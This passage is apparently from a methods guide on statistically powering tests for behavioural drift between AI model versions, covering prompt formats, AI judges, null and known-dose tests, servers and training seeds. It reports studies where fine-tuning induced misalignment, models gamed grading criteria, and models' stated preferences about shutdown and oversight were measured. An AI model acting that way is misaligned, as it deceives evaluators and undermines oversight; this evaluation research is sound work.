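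Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour mainly in one prompt format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. Fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned in the ordinary format, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% for the mixture with 20% insecure code and 25% for the one with 90%. The researchers chose this format because it resembles the training data, so the result is close to a worst case and a poor estimate of how much a shift varies between ordinary formats.

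The shift between two versions varies less across formats when both respond similarly to a change of format. Suppose each version's rate of declining varies between formats with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the two versions' format effects are uncorrelated, the shift has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. If the effects correlate at 0.95, the standard deviation is √(2 × 10² × 0.05), or about 3 points.

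### The cost of relying on one format

The plan with 95 items and ten answers per item from each version has an MDE of 5 points and so a standard error of 5/2.8, or 1.79 points. That plan covers only the format it uses. If the claim is about the value in any reasonable format, the evaluator has to treat the format as a random draw, as with items, and add its variance. With *F* formats and a standard deviation of 3 points between them,

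standard error = √(1.79² + 3²/*F*).

With one format, the standard error is 3.5 points and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 9.8 points, almost double the planned value. Unlimited items would remove the 1.79-point error from sampling items but not the 3-point error from the choice of format, so the MDE could not fall below 2.8 × 3, or 8.4 points. Dividing the same 95 items among four formats lowers the MDE to 6.5 points without requiring more answers.

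These figures assume that the evaluator already knows how much the shift varies between formats. An evaluator who must estimate it from the formats in the test has only as many observations as there are formats, and needs the wider cut-offs of the t distribution:

| Formats | MDE if the variation is known (points) | MDE if the test must estimate it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | cannot be estimated |
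| 4 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Four formats give a very poor estimate of this variation. Even if the evaluator measured the shift in each format without error, an observed standard deviation of 3 points would be compatible with a true value from 1.7 to 11 points. Browne's remedy for small pilots is to plan with the upper 80% limit of the standard deviation, which would raise it from 3 to 5.2 points and the MDE with four formats from 6.5 to 8.8 points.

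Restoring the MDE to 5 points requires both more formats and more items. If the standard deviation between formats is known to be 3 points, the test needs about 323 items with four formats or 147 with eight, and no number of items is enough with only one or two formats. Someone who only wants to know how the model behaves in a single product that always uses the same format can ignore the variation between formats and keep the original 95 items.

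### Judges whose errors depend on the version

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. This is right about a constant offset, but a judge that sometimes mislabels replies also shrinks the shift. Suppose it recognises 95% of the replies that decline an offer and 90% of those that do not. The measured rate is then

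measured rate = 0.95 × true rate + 0.10 × (1 − true rate),

and the measured shift is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 times the true one. A true fall of 5 points appears as 4.25. If the pilot used the same judge, its variances already include the judge's errors, so the evaluator only has to plan for the smaller shift, which takes 131 items instead of 95.

Judge errors are more harmful when their rates differ between versions. If the new version declines as often as the old one but more politely, the judge might recognise only 91% of its refusals instead of 95%. If both versions truly refuse 85% of the time, the test would show a false fall of 3.4 points. Adding more items would make this false result look more certain. Checking the judge against human labels is expensive because reliably detecting a difference between 95% and 91% takes about 630 hand-labelled refusals from each version.

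Such a bias can show up when a different judge scores the replies, but not when the same judge scores them twice. Kaplan's estimate that the classifier accounts for 2% to 16% of the variability in paired comparisons therefore does not include it. Kaplan's two judges usually agreed, but they differed on the effect of fine-tuning on correct medical advice when Qwen's reasoning was off. The yes-or-no classifier rated the fine-tuned model 5 points more aligned on self-interest than the unmodified one, while the graded judge rated it slightly less aligned, by 0.14 on the seven-point scale. The classifier's result only just reached significance.

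*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives a similar example from 100 stored answers by models trained on either insecure or secure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the two groups 1.04 points apart on average, while GPT-4.1-mini, which gave many more extreme scores, scored them 0.54 apart. With so few answers, some of the disagreement may be chance.

Even judges that agree closely can support different conclusions. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), three judges scored thousands of answers from fine-tuned models, and the scores of two of them each correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.95. Scores from two judges showed that two kinds of training had equivalent effects, but scores from the third, a Gemini model, showed a small but significant difference of 0.6 points. A high correlation means that judges rank answers similarly, but they can still find different average shifts.

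### How many judges to use

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out how far a second judge can help. Nine judges rated answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5. When the same judges score two systems on the same items, a judge's overall strictness cancels, and so does the difficulty of an item. What remains is

variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²_si/*n*_i + σ²_sj/*n*_j + σ²_sij/(*n*_i*n*_j) + σ²_e/(*n*_i*n*_j*n*_r)].

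The subscripts *s*, *i* and *j* stand for system, item and judge, and *n*_r is the number of times each judge scores an answer. The first term covers items that favour one system, and the second covers judges that favour one system. The third covers particular combinations of system, item and judge, and the fourth covers random variation in the scores. Adding items changes every term except the second, which does not contain the number of items.

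This term was large in Anand's data. With 30 items and one judge, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, for the difference to be significant. With unlimited items, the range would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points. Anand calls these minimum detectable differences but calculates them with a factor of 1.96, so the MDEs at 80% power with unlimited items are 0.57 to 1.56 points. These minimums are likely too high for a drift test, because judges probably respond more similarly to two versions of one model than to Anand's systems, which ranged from 2024 models to current frontier models.

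An evaluator can include judges in the plan in the same way as formats. For *F* formats and *J* judges,

standard error = √[(ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K)/*n* + ω²_F/*F* + ω²_J/*J*],

where ω_F and ω_J are the standard deviations of the shift between formats and between judges. This leaves out any further variation specific to a combination of format and judge. If ω_F is 3 points and ω_J is 2, the running plan has an MDE of 11.3 points with one format and one judge, and 7.3 points with four formats and three judges. More judges are usually cheaper than more formats because they can score stored answers, whereas each new format needs new ones.

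The judges should come from different developers. Anand found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed 2.2 times as much as those from the same family. Running one judge through two providers produced at most 5% of the disagreement between distinct models, so it added almost no independent information. Having each judge score an answer once, rather than repeatedly, was best at every budget Anand examined. Repeated scores may also be copies from a provider's cache, as 99.8% of Anand's were at first.

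Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used two judges from different families to measure how fine-tuning changes eight kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated the shift under each judge and then averaged the two shifts, so they did not have to treat the judges' scales as comparable. Averaging the scores first would give the same answer for a simple difference in percentage points, but calculating separate shifts also shows whether the shift differs between judges.

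Changing the judge's task may help more than adding judges. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score, the variance from judges favouring particular systems fell to about a hundredth of the variance between systems. This part of the study had only four judges and 11 systems in its main analysis, but the improvement was larger than its uncertainty. In a drift test, a judge could compare one answer from each version and say which declines more firmly. The judge should see every pair in both orders, because systems won 8.6 points more often when their answers came first. This advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so it would not reliably cancel out.

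### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a general method for planning tests with several sources of error. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement, where the sources were usually the items, the human raters and the occasion. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to AI essay marking and contrasts it with classical test theory, which combines all error into one term.

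The theory calls each source of variation a facet. In a generalizability study, or G study, researchers run a pilot that varies the facets and estimate how much variance each facet and combination of facets contributes. In a decision study, or D study, they divide these variances by the numbers of items, formats and judges in a proposed design to predict its error. The earlier calculation of the number of items from ω² and σ² was a D study with two sources of error.

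A pilot for the running case could test both versions on the same 30 items in each of four formats, with three judges scoring every answer. Because every item appears in every format, the evaluator can separate format effects on the shift that are shared by all items from those specific to certain items. The item-specific effects average out over more items.

A drift test should use the standard error rather than the generalizability coefficient that many studies report. The coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things measured. It depends on how much the tested models differ, so it would be zero after an update that changed nothing, however precise the test was. It is also harder to estimate. In Anand's data, the interval for the smallest significant difference was about ±7% of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between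 systems was more than ±100%.

### Hung's comparison of five formats

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied generalizability theory to the formats researchers use to measure what AI models prefer. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, in five formats, with five repetitions of each. In one format the model made a forced choice, and in another it predicted its own choice. In two others it could collect points that came with an increasingly severe penalty, described in numbers or in words, and Hung recorded when it stopped. In the last, it gave an exchange rate between outcomes.

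Hung had to drop three of the eight models because the analysis required a score for every combination. Hermes often ran out of tokens before answering. Claude refused 18% of the questions and answered every scored exchange-rate question with zero. Llama also had missing scores. The results therefore describe the five models that answered nearly everything.

The five formats also gave scores in different units. Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and format, which removed any difference in overall level and left only how each model ranked the 15 outcomes. Two variances then describe what is specific to a model. The part of its ranking that all formats share had a variance of 0.0279, and the part that changed with the format had a variance of 0.1963. The dependence on format is

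0.1963/(0.0279 + 0.1963) = 87.6%.

Some of this dependence would appear even if the formats did not matter, because limited data make the two parts hard to separate. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which every format measured the same preferences. The calculated dependence averaged 27.8% and was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations. The measured dependence was higher than in any of the 200 simulations.

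The same variances give the generalizability coefficient of a model's ranking. The variance of repeated answers was 0.3279, so with five formats and five repetitions

coefficient = 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.35.

The coefficient is 0.05 with one format and one answer, and would be only 0.12 with one format and unlimited answers. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten would raise it from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

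The exception was whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, which had a coefficient of 0.894, so a different set of formats would probably order the models in much the same way. The coefficients for attitudes to criticism and to the properties of a successor model were above 0.70. Hung found no stable difference between models on four outcomes, including the deletion of the model's weights. The number of formats a test needs therefore depends heavily on the value it measures.

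It also depends on how different the formats are. Across the 15 outcomes, the rankings from the forced choice and the self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points formats correlated at 0.86. The forced choice correlated with the two points formats at only 0.01 and −0.29. The negative value may be an error in orientation, since Hung had to write part of the wording for the format with verbal costs. Even so, a test that used these four formats would have closer to two independent ones.

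### Why differences between models do not settle the question

Hung's 87.6% does not apply directly to a drift test, because it describes differences between models from different developers, which can respond to a format in unrelated ways. Two versions of one model share most of their training and probably respond more alike, so more of a format's effect cancels when the two are compared.

The standardisation is a further obstacle. If a new version became less willing to accept every outcome, by the same amount in every format, standardising the scores would erase the shift. A drift test usually measures this kind of change in level and requires an estimate of how much it varies between formats. In Hung's analysis, standardisation makes that variation zero by construction.

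In Hung's data, the pair closest to a comparison of versions is Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3.1, which share base weights but had different later training. Their rankings correlated at only 0.05, but Hermes gave usable answers to just 37% of the questions, so its ranking may be mostly noise.

Messing offers a more useful figure from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. The data covered 17 models under six harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools. Harnesses suited some models better than others, and this model-specific effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The difference between two models would therefore vary between harnesses with a standard deviation of about 5 points. For two versions of one model, the running example's 3 points is a reasonable guess, but only a pilot with several formats can show whether it is right for a particular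 update.

### Messing's decomposition of judges and prompts

Messing analyses evaluations with a mixed model, which treats each score as a sum of effects:

score = average + item + prompt wording + temperature + model + interactions between pairs of these + noise.

Here "model" can be the judge or the tested model. Messing treats items and wordings as random effects, and temperatures and models, which researchers choose deliberately, as fixed. In a simplified form, the projected variance of an average score from *N* items, *V* wordings and *M* judges is

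variance = item/*N* + wording/*V* + judge/*M* + (item × judge)/(*N* × *M*) + (wording × judge)/(*V* × *M*) + smaller terms.

Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which funded the work. Three judges classified each of 141 responses from four models as safe or unsafe. The choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each judge added 12.4%. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%.

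Adding items does not reduce the variance from judges or from the interaction between wording and judge. Together these make up 56% of the variance, so even unlimited items would reduce the standard error by no more than about a quarter. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination of the five wordings and three judges eight times would have cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

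These shares apply to one average score. In a drift test, the largest share cancels if the same judges score both versions. Disagreement about particular responses does not cancel completely, because the two versions give different responses, but it averages out over items. A judge that consistently favours one version's style is more damaging, and Messing notes that the model leaves out interactions between the judge and the tested system. Anand's formula includes them, so it is the better guide for comparing versions.

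Messing also tested how best to spend a fixed budget on MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge. The test compared three strategies with 200 questions available. The strategy guided by a D study asked new questions until it ran out, then asked them again in other wordings. A second strategy asked each question three times in the same wording, and its error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the guided strategy. A third asked each question once in one wording. It could not improve after using up the 200 questions, and at large budgets its error was about twice that of the guided strategy. Varying the wording is therefore a good use of the budget once the questions have run out, even though all the effects of wording together made up only 2.7% of the variance.

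### Why the two studies rank prompts so differently

Hung found that the prompt affected a model's measured preferences more than anything else did, while Messing found that it had little effect. The results differ mainly because the two studies changed different things. Hung changed the task and the answer format but kept one wording of each. Messing's rules allow different wordings but require the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method to stay the same.

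Messing excluded one prompt from the MMLU analysis that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Without that instruction, many replies ran on until they were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

On AILuminate, the wording of the judges' instructions varied while the tested models' responses stayed the same, so the figure of less than 0.5% provides no evidence about how a model would respond to different questions.

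The percentages also measure different things. Hung's 87.6% is a share of the variance specific to a model, which was only about a fifth of the total variance in the scores. Messing's percentages are shares of the variance of an average. Anand criticises Messing's approach for treating the item as the thing being measured, which is better suited to studying how reliably judges label answers than to comparing systems.

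Other studies suggest that the effect of wording depends on the format. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five language models reword its prompts. The values that models claimed to hold changed moderately with the wording, but their value-related decisions were highly stable. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a plain prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitated document retrieval, and attributed little of the variance to prompts. Neither study compared versions of the same model.

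In a drift test, paraphrases within one format cannot replace a second format. An evaluator who can test only a few formats should choose ones that differ in kind, such as a forced choice, an open question and a task in which the model has to act. If the measured shift differs between formats, the evaluator should report a result for each one, because an average over three or four formats is a weak basis for a claim about all formats.

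## Checking the test on an unchanged model and on a known change

A drift test planned with the earlier formulas can still give wrong results, because its variances come from a small pilot and its scores from an imperfect judge. Evaluators can check it with a null test, which compares two independent sets of answers from the same unchanged version and should find no shift. They can also compare a version with a copy they have deliberately altered. This is called a known-dose test, and it should detect a shift.

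Kaplan used both checks in the drift study that supplied the 85% rate for the running case. The study covers two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan gave them 30 items on self-interest (whether the model declines resources its task does not need) and 30 on oversight (whether it accepts being stopped or modified), each in six paraphrases. The study also used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, in one wording each. Every version of each model answered every prompt twice.

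### Two sets of answers from one version

The running plan has 95 items and ten answers per item, with an answer variance of 0.10. If we run the whole test twice on the old version, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √[(0.01 + 0.01)/95], or 1.45 points. About 95% of null tests should therefore give a difference between −2.8 and +2.8 points. A result well outside that range suggests a fault, such as a change to the judge's prompt between the two batches.

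In a null test, which compares an unchanged model with itself, the expected difference is zero however biased the judge is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that both sets of answers come from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change the expected difference. A null test therefore cannot reveal a judge that favours the new version's style.

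In the drift study, Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model, fine-tuning and settings. On self-interest, the average difference was 0.6 points and a typical difference was about 3 points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases on self-interest, the number expected by chance, in 1 of 40 on oversight, and in none on harmful requests. This check is loose, because two false alarms in 40 are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 17%, and three in all 120 comparisons with a rate from 0.5% to 7%. A single clean null test is very weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a test with a 15% rate would come out clean 85% of the time.

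A null test also understates the noise in a real comparison. When nothing has changed, the shift is zero on every item, so ω² is zero and only the answers and the judge contribute noise. In the running plan, the standard error is 1.45 points in a null test and 1.79 in a real comparison. An evaluator who planned from the null test alone would calculate an MDE of 4.1 points instead of 5.

The null test is worth running on both the old and new versions. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, put 440 unsafe requests to the same models five times, before and after fine-tuning. Scores generally varied more between runs for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

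If two sets of answers almost never differ, rather than differing 20% of the time as expected in the running example, the provider is probably returning stored copies.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports an early comparison of this kind. It put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and found that 27% of the model's opinions changed. Between two runs of the same version, answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The 27% is too far above those rates to be chance. All three rates count changes in either direction, so they do not measure a net shift.

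Repeating the same procedure cannot detect a fault that affects only the new version, such as an error in the software that loads it. Kaplan's earlier study therefore included a second null test using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the full model accepts or replaces each token under a rule that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. The answers pass through much more software than usual but should score the same. During development, this test revealed two programming faults that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. The final run on Llama showed a difference of −0.14 on a seven-point scale, with an interval that just excluded zero, and Kaplan could not find the cause. For a fine-tuned model, an evaluator could attach extra weights that are all zero to the old version and run it through the same software as the new one.

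### What Kaplan's noise figures imply for the number of items

The null test also helps show where the noise comes from. Kaplan had the judge score 600 stored replies a second time, and it gave 98.5% of them the same label. The shares given earlier for self-interest come from this rescoring and the null test. The judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%, and real differences between items in the size of the shift for at most 25%. A more consistent judge would therefore hardly improve the test.

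These shares describe a single pair of answers, one from each version. Each item had 12 pairs, and averaging them does not reduce the part of the shift shared by the item's paraphrases. Kaplan's design effects ranged from 0.9 to 3.0, and the highest implies a correlation of 2/11, or 0.18, within items. The shared part then makes up 12 × 0.18/3.0, or about 73%, of the variance of an item's average difference. In the comparison with that design effect, adding new items would have helped far more than collecting more answers to the old ones, even though randomness caused most of the variance in a single pair.

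The MDEs for self-interest depended on how close the model was to always giving the aligned answer. The number of items needed to detect a five-point shift is 30 × (MDE/5)²:

| Comparison on self-interest | MDE with 30 items (points) | Items for a 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful advice against correct advice | 3.2 | 12 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct advice against unmodified | 6.5 | 51 |
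| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful advice against correct advice | 8.0 | 77 |
| Llama: correct advice against unmodified | 10.8 | 140 |

A test with this layout therefore needs roughly 50 to 140 items to detect a five-point shift when scores are not near the ceiling. The harmful requests had MDEs of 11 to 23 points, so by the same formula they would need about 170 to 760 questions, partly because each had only one wording.

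The figure of 12 items in the first row is misleading because Qwen, with reasoning on, already gave the aligned answer about 97% of the time. A change that lowers an 85% rate by five points would lower a 96.6% rate by only 1.35 points, assuming the log-odds fall by the same amount, and detecting that smaller drop takes about 170 items. A low MDE when the starting rate is close to 100% therefore does not mean the test is more sensitive to the underlying change.

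The other figures may also be too low, because they come from comparisons with little or no drift. When Qwen shifted by 30 points with its reasoning off, the interval ran from 21 to 40 points, which corresponds to an MDE of 13 points. Detecting a five-point shift that varied as much between items would take about 200 items.

### Why the overall score missed two changes

Kaplan's preliminary run, described earlier, had only 47 items, and the test on the overall score for seven values missed falls of about 18 points on self-interest and 16 on oversight. The 95% interval for the overall change ran from −8.2 to +2.4 points, which implies an MDE of about 7.6 points. If the seven values had equal weight and the other five had stayed the same, two falls averaging 17 points would have lowered the overall score by 4.9 points, a change the test would have detected less than half the time.

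The problem is worse when only one value shifts. Compared with testing that value on its own share of the items, averaging over seven values divides the shift by seven but the standard error by only √7, so the overall score needs seven times as many items to detect the same change. Testing each value separately requires 60% more items because there are seven tests, but the total is still less than a quarter of what the overall score needs.

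### A version altered by a known amount

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers in the medical training data, called the dose. The questions and training settings stayed the same, and each larger dose contained all the harmful answers of the smaller ones. Measured against the correct-advice version, these are the shifts in the rate of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

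| Dose | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Testing a series of doses shows how large a change must be before the test detects it. With reasoning off, the 50% dose produced a shift well above the MDE, while the 25% dose produced a 4.7-point shift that the test could not distinguish from zero. Detecting a shift of that size reliably would take about 87 items. With reasoning on, the first detectable shift came at the 90% dose, even though the MDE in points was less than half the MDE with reasoning off.

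The same known change to a model can produce effects of different sizes. In the earlier study, Kaplan predicted the effect of two shortcuts that skip some of a model's layers, based on losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points on the seven-point scale in previous runs. The new losses were 1.07 and 1.67 points. The test detected both and ranked them correctly, but the size of the loss had depended on the sampling method and the questions. An evaluator should therefore expect a test on a known change to confirm only the direction of the effect and its rough size.

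A larger share of harmful data does not always have a larger effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model instructed to answer in German write number sequences for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 30,000 examples, varying the share of these sequences and using ordinary sequences for other users as the rest. The fine-tuned model answered in German on 59% of prompts that mentioned Michael when 30% of the examples came from the German-speaking model, but never answered in German when all of them did. The ordinary examples seem to have taught the model to associate German with the name rather than the task.

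The same happened with examples of a model gaming its grading criteria. Under the system prompt used with those examples, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time after training on the examples alone and 16% of the time when they made up a fifth of the data. Clarke and colleagues averaged only three training runs per setting, but the German effect is far larger than the variation between runs. Kaplan's harmful and correct answers were to the same questions and had no such marker, which may be why the effect grew steadily with the dose. An evaluator who builds a known-dose test should measure several doses before assuming that a larger dose has a stronger effect.

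The alteration can also fail to take hold. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Only two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with only one. If a drift test finds nothing after fine-tuning like this, the fine-tuning may have failed rather than the test. Kaplan checked for this by asking the models 240 medical questions that were not in the training data. With reasoning off, the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 54% as the dose increased, so the models had clearly learned what Kaplan meant to teach them.

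An evaluator who has an altered version of the model can also create a shift of an exact size by substituting some of its answers into a stored set. For Qwen with reasoning off, replacing a random 12% of the correct-advice version's answers with the fully harmful version's answers to the same prompts would lower the expected rate by about five points. If the test detects a shift the size of its MDE in about 80% of repetitions, the power calculation is sound for drift spread over the items in this way.

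Evaluators can do part of this checking before they query any model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* first ran its main statistic on simulated data, once with no effect and once with a planted one. The simulations showed that diminishing returns to extra training data would have looked like an effect in one simple comparison, so the study used a different baseline.

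### The setting nobody tested

At the 75% dose, Kaplan measured a fall of 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with reasoning off, using the same weights. A power calculation for a drift test therefore covers only the version tested, including its settings. Using 100 times as many items with reasoning on would lower the MDE from 3.2 to 0.3 points, but the estimate would settle near the small true shift in that setting and never approach 30 points.

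The ceiling accounts for part of the gap. With reasoning off, the rate of aligned answers fell from 88% to 57%. With reasoning on, the rate started at 96.6%, and the same change in log-odds would lower it by about 12 points, still ten times the fall that Kaplan saw. The model's internal activations also suggest that the training had changed it. On a measure related to power-seeking, the 75% version had moved 71% as far as the 100% version, and its answers with reasoning off had moved by the same proportion.

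In a separate experiment, even a little reasoning hid most of the shift. The fall at the 75% dose was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens, roughly a few sentences. The size of the fall also depended on how unfinished replies were handled. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, but in this one he cut the reasoning off and made the model answer. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, this method gave a detectable fall of 4 points, compared with about 1 in the main experiments.

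*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested four Qwen3 models on three safety benchmarks with reasoning on and off, and found more harmful answers with reasoning on in every case. For the 32-billion-parameter model on HarmBench, 30% of answers were harmful with reasoning on and 5% with it off. These rates describe unchanged models rather than shifts after an update, and they don't support testing only the setting that looks riskier. An evaluator should run the comparison in each setting that people will use, and base the number of items on the setting that needs more.

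Customers may not know whether the model they are calling has reasoning turned on. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) checked 15 providers' copies of the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash under default settings. Eleven reasoned on nearly every call, three never did, and one did on 38% of calls.

Kaplan's figures come from two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and from deliberately induced drift, so they may not carry over to larger models or to providers' updates. A single author reviewed all the items, which cover only ordinary chat and three of the eight values in the planned test. Two AI judges rated the prompts about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, and models may behave differently on prompts that resemble tests. Among the self-interest items, however, the most test-like ones shifted no more than the others. Kaplan calculated the MDEs and noise shares after the experiments, from the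 same data that these figures describe. The range of 50 to 140 items is therefore a reasonable first guess for a similar test, and an estimate from a pilot on the model in question should replace it.

### Servers, dates and providers

Two sets of answers collected in one session share a server, date and provider, so the null test misses variation caused by changes in any of these. Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on two server instances, and its rate of aligned answers on self-interest was 2.8 points lower on the later one, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan excluded replies that misread the question and took no position. Most of Kaplan's comparisons with reasoning on were between different instances, so gaps of up to 3 points in those comparisons may not be drift.

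Servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *CoRun* (2026), which presents a method for making outputs repeatable, traces this to numerical precision and batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting small differences in rounding can change one token and, with it, the rest of the answer. Some serving software now prevents this by fixing the order of the calculations.

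Results vary most between runs when answers are long. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a model given the same instruction scored between 61.0% and 64.3% on school maths problems across runs, and up to 9.8% of the problems changed between right and wrong. On tasks with short answers, at most 1.5% did. AI judges that run on shared servers also vary. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) sent 100 identical ranking requests to a judge at least a day apart and got the same ranking 78 times. Agreement was almost as low between runs on the same day, so the cause was mostly short-term variation, not an overnight change.

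The effects of dates are harder to catch, because two sets of answers collected on one day share the same date. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied only the date in the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, from January to December. The standard deviation of the model's MMLU accuracy was 0.78% of the average, more than from changes in batch size, precision or hardware. That is less than one percentage point, and nobody has shown how much dates affect answers about values, but an evaluator who compares new answers with ones stored six months ago should still set the same date for both where possible. Parikh sent no system prompt to GPT-5.5 and four other models and found that they had the date anyway.

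The model itself may change between the two halves of a null test if the evaluator reaches it through an intermediary. Parikh examined 96 copies of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing hosts, and found that 22 answered differently from other hosts' copies of the same model. One host served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the host, four of ten requests for Maverick were billed at that copy's token counts. An evaluator should use the same host throughout and record it with every answer.

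This kind of variation enters the plan the same way as variation between formats. Suppose the gap between two servers has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each version runs on its own server, the standard error in the example plan rises from 1.79 to √(1.79² + 1.5²), or 2.3 points, and the MDE rises from 5 to 6.5 points. Even with unlimited items, the MDE could not fall below 4.2 points. Running both versions on the same server, with their requests interleaved, removes most of this error at no extra cost. When that is impossible, the evaluator should run the null test across servers and days, so that the spread of its results includes the error expected in the real comparison.

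### When the training run is the unit to replicate

The number of training runs a study needs depends on what it claims. To test whether one particular update made a model more self-interested, a study can use that one version and add more test items. A claim that a kind of training data causes drift needs several runs, because a second run on the same data might give a different result. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a general rule to count units at the level where the experimental conditions are drawn afresh, which for a claim about training is the run. It suggests at least ten seeds, and preferably 30.

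The random seed used in fine-tuning can substantially affect a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the same harmless data with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. Sampling answers to 440 requests gives each score a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five scores from identical models would typically span less than 5 points.

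Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar spread in accuracy when they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. No difference between training recipes that they had spent weeks interpreting was as large as the gap between the best and worst of these runs. To compare two recipes, they calculate

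runs per recipe = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4/δ]²,

where 1.28 corresponds to 90% power. Their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. At 80% power, a five-point difference would need 13. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, especially when one of them collapsed and the other two nearly agreed.

Kaplan found less variation, but compared only three pairs of runs. With reasoning on, Qwen's shifts in the two runs were −1.2 and −2.3 points at the 75% dose, and −12.1 and −12.4 at 100%. Llama's were −31 and −25 at 100%. Each pair agreed within its margin of error, but Llama's margins are wide and Qwen was close to its ceiling, so these results don't rule out seed variation of several points away from the ceiling.

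Asking more questions cannot make up for having too few runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) treats the questions put to one run as a cluster and uses the correlation between their results as ρ. In the Greek study, the variance between runs is about ten times what 1,000 independent questions would produce. For a claim about the training recipe, 1,000 questions put to one run are therefore worth roughly 100 independent ones.

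An evaluator who wants to generalise over both runs and items needs to replicate both. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, trained each of two designs with the same 30 seeds and separated the sources of error with generalizability theory. With items in place of its game maps, the variance of one design's average score is

variance = run/*R* + item/*n* + (run × item)/(*R* × *n*) + answer/(*R* × *n* × K),

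for *R* runs, *n* items and K answers per item from each run. Only the first term stays the same as items and answers increase.

Checkpoints from a single training run do not count as extra runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements because they share a starting point and most of their training. For example, Wang averaged five consecutive checkpoints to reduce the answer noise in a comparison of two trained models, but each model still represented one training run.

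## Planning for repeated updates and for results that show no drift

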